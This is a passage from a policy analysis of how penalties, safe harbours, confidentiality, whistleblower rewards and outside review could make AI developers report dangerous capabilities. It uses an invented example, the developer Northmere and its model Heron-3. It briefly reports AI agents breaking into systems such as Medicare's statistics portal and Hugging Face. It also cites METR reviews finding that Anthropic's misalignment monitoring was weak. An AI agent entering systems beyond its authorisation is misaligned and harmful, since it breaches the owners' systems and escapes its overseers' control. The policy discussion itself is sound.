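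Antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing to limit competition, is a weaker reason for silence, because a confidential report to a government involves no agreement with a competitor. The legal risk is greater when companies warn each other about capabilities or discuss when to release models. OpenAI has talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), and an agreement to pause would be much closer to what antitrust law forbids than an exchange of test results. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. A similar statement about dangerous capabilities would take the government little effort. Companies could also send their findings to a coordinator, which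 would warn the others.

Some delays happen simply because staff want to finish investigating first. After an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings. The temptation to wait may be even stronger with a capability, because staff can always run another test and no victim is waiting for an answer.

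### What a company can gain by reporting too much

A company can also benefit from exaggerating a danger. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such as military AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

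A warning can be true even if the developer has a financial motive for giving it. AISI's tests confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, whatever Anthropic gained from the publicity. A confidential report is also poor advertising, since customers and investors never see it. Such a report could still distort policy, for example if a company exaggerated a danger that its safeguards addressed and its competitors' did not. Officials can limit this risk by asking for the name of the test and the score, and by having someone else repeat the test.

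Fear of penalties can also lead companies to report too much. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that if the law defines dangerous capabilities vaguely, companies will report anything that might count, and the coordinator may be unable to cope. Its example is the CyberTipline, the US system through which online platforms must report any apparent child sexual abuse material they find. Platforms that don't can be fined. The CyberTipline received about 36 million reports in 2023. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to identify the urgent reports, partly because many lacked basic information.

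The volume of CyberTipline reports also reflects how much abuse material exists, so fear of fines only partly explains it. AI developers would send far fewer reports, so the more useful lesson for them is that a report without the information the recipient needs to judge its urgency can waste nearly as much time as a false one.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

As an invented example, suppose a report would delay a release and cost the company $20 million, and that somebody discovers one case of silence in ten. Let *C* be the cost of reporting, *p* the chance of discovery and *F* the penalty. A company that cares only about money will report if the expected penalty is greater than the cost:

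p × F > C, so F > C / p

With these figures, the penalty must exceed $20 million / 0.1, or $200 million. The AI Incident Reporting Act, the bill in Congress, would set a maximum penalty of $2 million a day, so a developer would have to stay silent for 100 days to reach that level.

Northmere, the fictional developer of Heron-3, could owe $174 million in penalties if it said nothing between the bill's deadline and the model's release. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be $17.4 million. Staying silent would gain Northmere $20 million, so it would still come out $2.6 million ahead. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly affect the decision.

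The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the fine.

| Chance that someone discovers the silence | Penalty needed | Days of silence at $2 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 million | 200 |
| 10% | $200 million | 100 |
| 25% | $80 million | 40 |
| 50% | $40 million | 20 |

This calculation leaves out the company's reputation and its staff. If exposure would also cost Northmere $50 million in lost customers, a fine of $150 million would be enough. Heron-3 also has 35 employees working on it, and if each had an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one did. Adding the original 10% chance of discovery by other means raises the overall chance of discovery to about 37%, and the penalty needed would fall to roughly $55 million, or 27 days of silence. The employees' decisions would not really be independent, because colleagues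 influence one another, but small individual chances would still add up across the staff.

A developer's silence is also much more likely to be discovered if someone causes harm using the unreported capability. Investigators would then look for evidence of what the developer knew, and the resulting lawsuits could cost more than any fine for staying silent.

Other omitted factors make silence more attractive. Courts may impose penalties well below the maximum, and may take years to do so. A delay might also cost far more than $20 million, since a developer whose model earned $5 million a day would lose that much in four days.

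But not every report would cause a delay. If only one in five did, the expected cost of reporting would be $4 million, and a $40 million penalty would be enough. A government can therefore strengthen the incentive to report by being predictable. Suppose the $20 million cost comes from a 40-day delay. If officials had to decide within ten days whether to intervene, the cost would usually be about $5 million, and the penalty needed would fall to $50 million.

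Fining developers for silence has two drawbacks, both of which grow with the size of the fine. It gives them a reason not to test at all, unless the law also requires testing. It also encourages defensive reporting, where developers submit results that are unlikely to be reportable in order to avoid a fine. If the expected penalty for leaving out a reportable result is $20 million and a routine report costs $10,000 to write, a developer has a financial reason to report any result with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being reportable. A narrow definition of what to report would reduce defensive reporting, as would a standard form that requires a comparison with the previous model.

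### Safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company that reports in good faith from some of the consequences of what it discloses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. Kara notes that the public learned of the summer's AI break-ins from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies whose systems the agents had entered, and government evaluators. He takes this as a sign of important gaps in the existing reporting rules. California officials had said that even the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold.

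The brief pairs leniency with stricter duties. Developers would have to report near-misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The rules would specify which data companies must preserve, and independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would also have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they had made them. This combination is sensible because a company could otherwise delete its logs and claim protection for a summary they contradicted. The brief deals with incidents, but the same bargain could apply to capability reports, with developers receiving protection in return for a prompt notice and the underlying test results.

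*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near-misses either liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits. A credit is less reassuring to companies than liability protection, since a regulator decides later how much it counts, but it leaves officials free to punish a company that behaved recklessly.

European aviation law is evidence that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the EU combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", in which people aren't punished for honest mistakes they report, and it requires officials to remove identifying details. The law is a less convincing model for AI developers because it mainly protects individuals such as pilots and mechanics, whereas the AI proposals would protect companies. Removing names also hides the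 source of a report better when there are hundreds of airlines than when there are about half a dozen developers.

A safe harbour that is too broad would let a company gain immunity by confessing. The protection should cover the report itself, but not everything the report describes. The AI Incident Reporting Act protects the report by barring courts from admitting it as evidence against the company. Unclear limits are also a problem, because companies may withhold a report if they fear the protection doesn't cover it, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out.

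In the invented example, a safe harbour against fines and lawsuits would not change the $20 million cost, because that cost came from the delay. A short, fixed review period would reduce it while still letting officials delay a dangerous release.

### Confidentiality

Companies may be more candid when fewer people will read what they write. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with a fuller private version that METR could read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

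The two statements are consistent, but the private one would have been more useful to an official. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers of the public statement would have had little idea how close the decision was.

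Confidential reports are therefore worth having, but competitors and independent researchers can't check them for mistakes, so the government needs staff who can. Officials could also publish the number of reports they received, the broad kinds of danger described, and how long each company took to send its reports.

### Employees who speak up

Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Developing a model that can write exploits is not illegal, so an employee who told an agency about one might have little protection. If the law required the company to report this capability, failing to do so would be illegal, and existing protections would be more likely to apply.

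California's SB 53 goes further by protecting employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an alarming test result might not qualify.

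Without a trusted confidential channel, employees may speak publicly or not at all. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in AI development. ABC News reports that the AI companies used the post to draw attention to their own safety work. A public resignation can start a debate, but officials cannot do much without test results, and an employee who published the results might help attackers.

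Money also affects the decision. Staff often own shares in their company, and what they report could lower the value of those shares. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public.

A reward could offset such losses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. On a $200 million penalty, that would be $20 million to $60 million. This would be a strong incentive, but if the fine grew every day, an employee could earn more by waiting to report. A reward for reporting capabilities should therefore depend on how early the employee came forward.

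### How far can an outsider check a developer's account?

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

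The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not inspect its systems. Examples missing from the public version still led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but readers have to trust that a less convenient review would also have appeared.

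An outsider can find specific errors as well as weak arguments. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

Preparing for an outside check can itself reveal problems. Anthropic's own search missed the fourth break-in, but the company found it because staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR.

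Access has since improved. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). They also received company computers and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto whether they publish their risk analysis. It can still redact confidential information, as it did heavily in the November assessment of its research speed. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions had rarely affected the conclusions. The difference may be that research speed is closer to what competitors want to know.

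Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that better access is not enough, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they do not show that its findings, several of which were unwelcome to Anthropic, are wrong.

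In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and AI companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could prove false. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

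Her objection applies less to many capability reports. "Heron-3 succeeded against 11 of 40 test systems" is a definite claim, and an auditor with access to the model could repeat the test. A statement that the model has no dangerous abilities would be much harder to check, because the auditor would have to think of every test the company might have left out. A legal right of access would help auditors check both kinds of claim, since a company could not withdraw access after a critical finding.

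### Lessons from older duties

Other industries have had to report dangers before anyone is hurt for decades. The US rules on chemicals and nuclear components impose a duty. The securities rule imposes none, but protects companies that choose to publish forecasts. Applied to Heron-3, whose hacking ability Northmere discovered on April 30 and which it released on August 2, their deadlines would be as follows:

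| US rule | When notice is due | Date for Heron-3 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | At least 90 days before manufacture begins | May 4, counting back from release |
| Substantial chemical risks | "Immediately", which in practice usually means within 30 days | May 30 |
| Defects in nuclear components | Up to 60 days to evaluate, about a week to inform a senior officer, then 2 days to notify the regulator | Early July |
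| Securities forecasts | No deadline | None |

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical and hand over the safety data it has, but it generally does not have to run new tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an EPA estimate that only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data. An AI law that required notice of a training run but no evaluations could also produce notices with little safety test data.

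The second chemical duty is closer to a capability report. A company must tell the EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk, even if nobody has been harmed. Many companies did not comply. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties, capped at $1 million per company, to those that searched their files and handed over what they should have reported. They submitted more than 10,000 documents. This is some of the best evidence that limited leniency can get companies to disclose information, although it worked only because they also feared the full penalties.

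In 2005, the chemical company DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. Some of that information dated from 1981, and the EPA learned of it two decades later from a lawyer who was suing the company. The fine was the largest of its kind the agency had ever obtained, but it would be far too small to deter silence in the invented AI example.

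The comparison with chemicals fails in two ways. First, a chemical's toxicity stays the same and laboratories have standard ways to measure it, while a model can become more dangerous during training or when someone gives it better tools. Second, a report that a solvent causes birth defects is of little use to an attacker, but thieves who learn that a model can break into banks know which model to steal.

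Nuclear suppliers and plant operators have to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, even if no accident has occurred. A director or another responsible officer has the duty to notify, and can be personally fined for knowingly failing to do so. An AI law could copy both rules. A named executive might be less willing than a company to treat a fine as a business expense.

Compliance has been imperfect even in this closely supervised industry. In 2011 the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that more than a quarter of US nuclear plant operators had failed to report some defects properly. Some believed they had to report a defect only if it had caused an event covered by a separate incident-reporting rule. AI companies could easily make the same mistake if a law combined capability and incident reporting in one system without explaining the difference.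 The commission had also not fined an operator for such a failure in at least eight years, so operators may not have taken the threat of a penalty seriously.

The main difference from AI is that a nuclear component has a specification, so an engineer can compare a valve with its design and see that it is defective. Nobody has written a complete specification of what a general-purpose model must not be able to do, and a model with a dangerous ability may be working exactly as its developer intended. Regulators would have to list such abilities before a similar duty could work for AI.

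Under a 1995 securities law, investors generally cannot win damages over a company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that the company knew it was false. Accounting researchers Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that high-technology companies issued more forecasts after the law took effect. A similar rule could encourage developers to report on planned AI models, because they would have less reason to fear being wrong.

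This protection does not stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from taking action, and it excludes initial public offerings, such as the one Anthropic filed papers for in October. Companies have a reason to give investors forecasts, because forecasts can support the share price, but they usually gain nothing by telling an official that their next model will be dangerous. Investors can also check a forecast against the company's published results a few months later. Officials could check a capability forecast only if the developer had to run the relevant test and send them the score.
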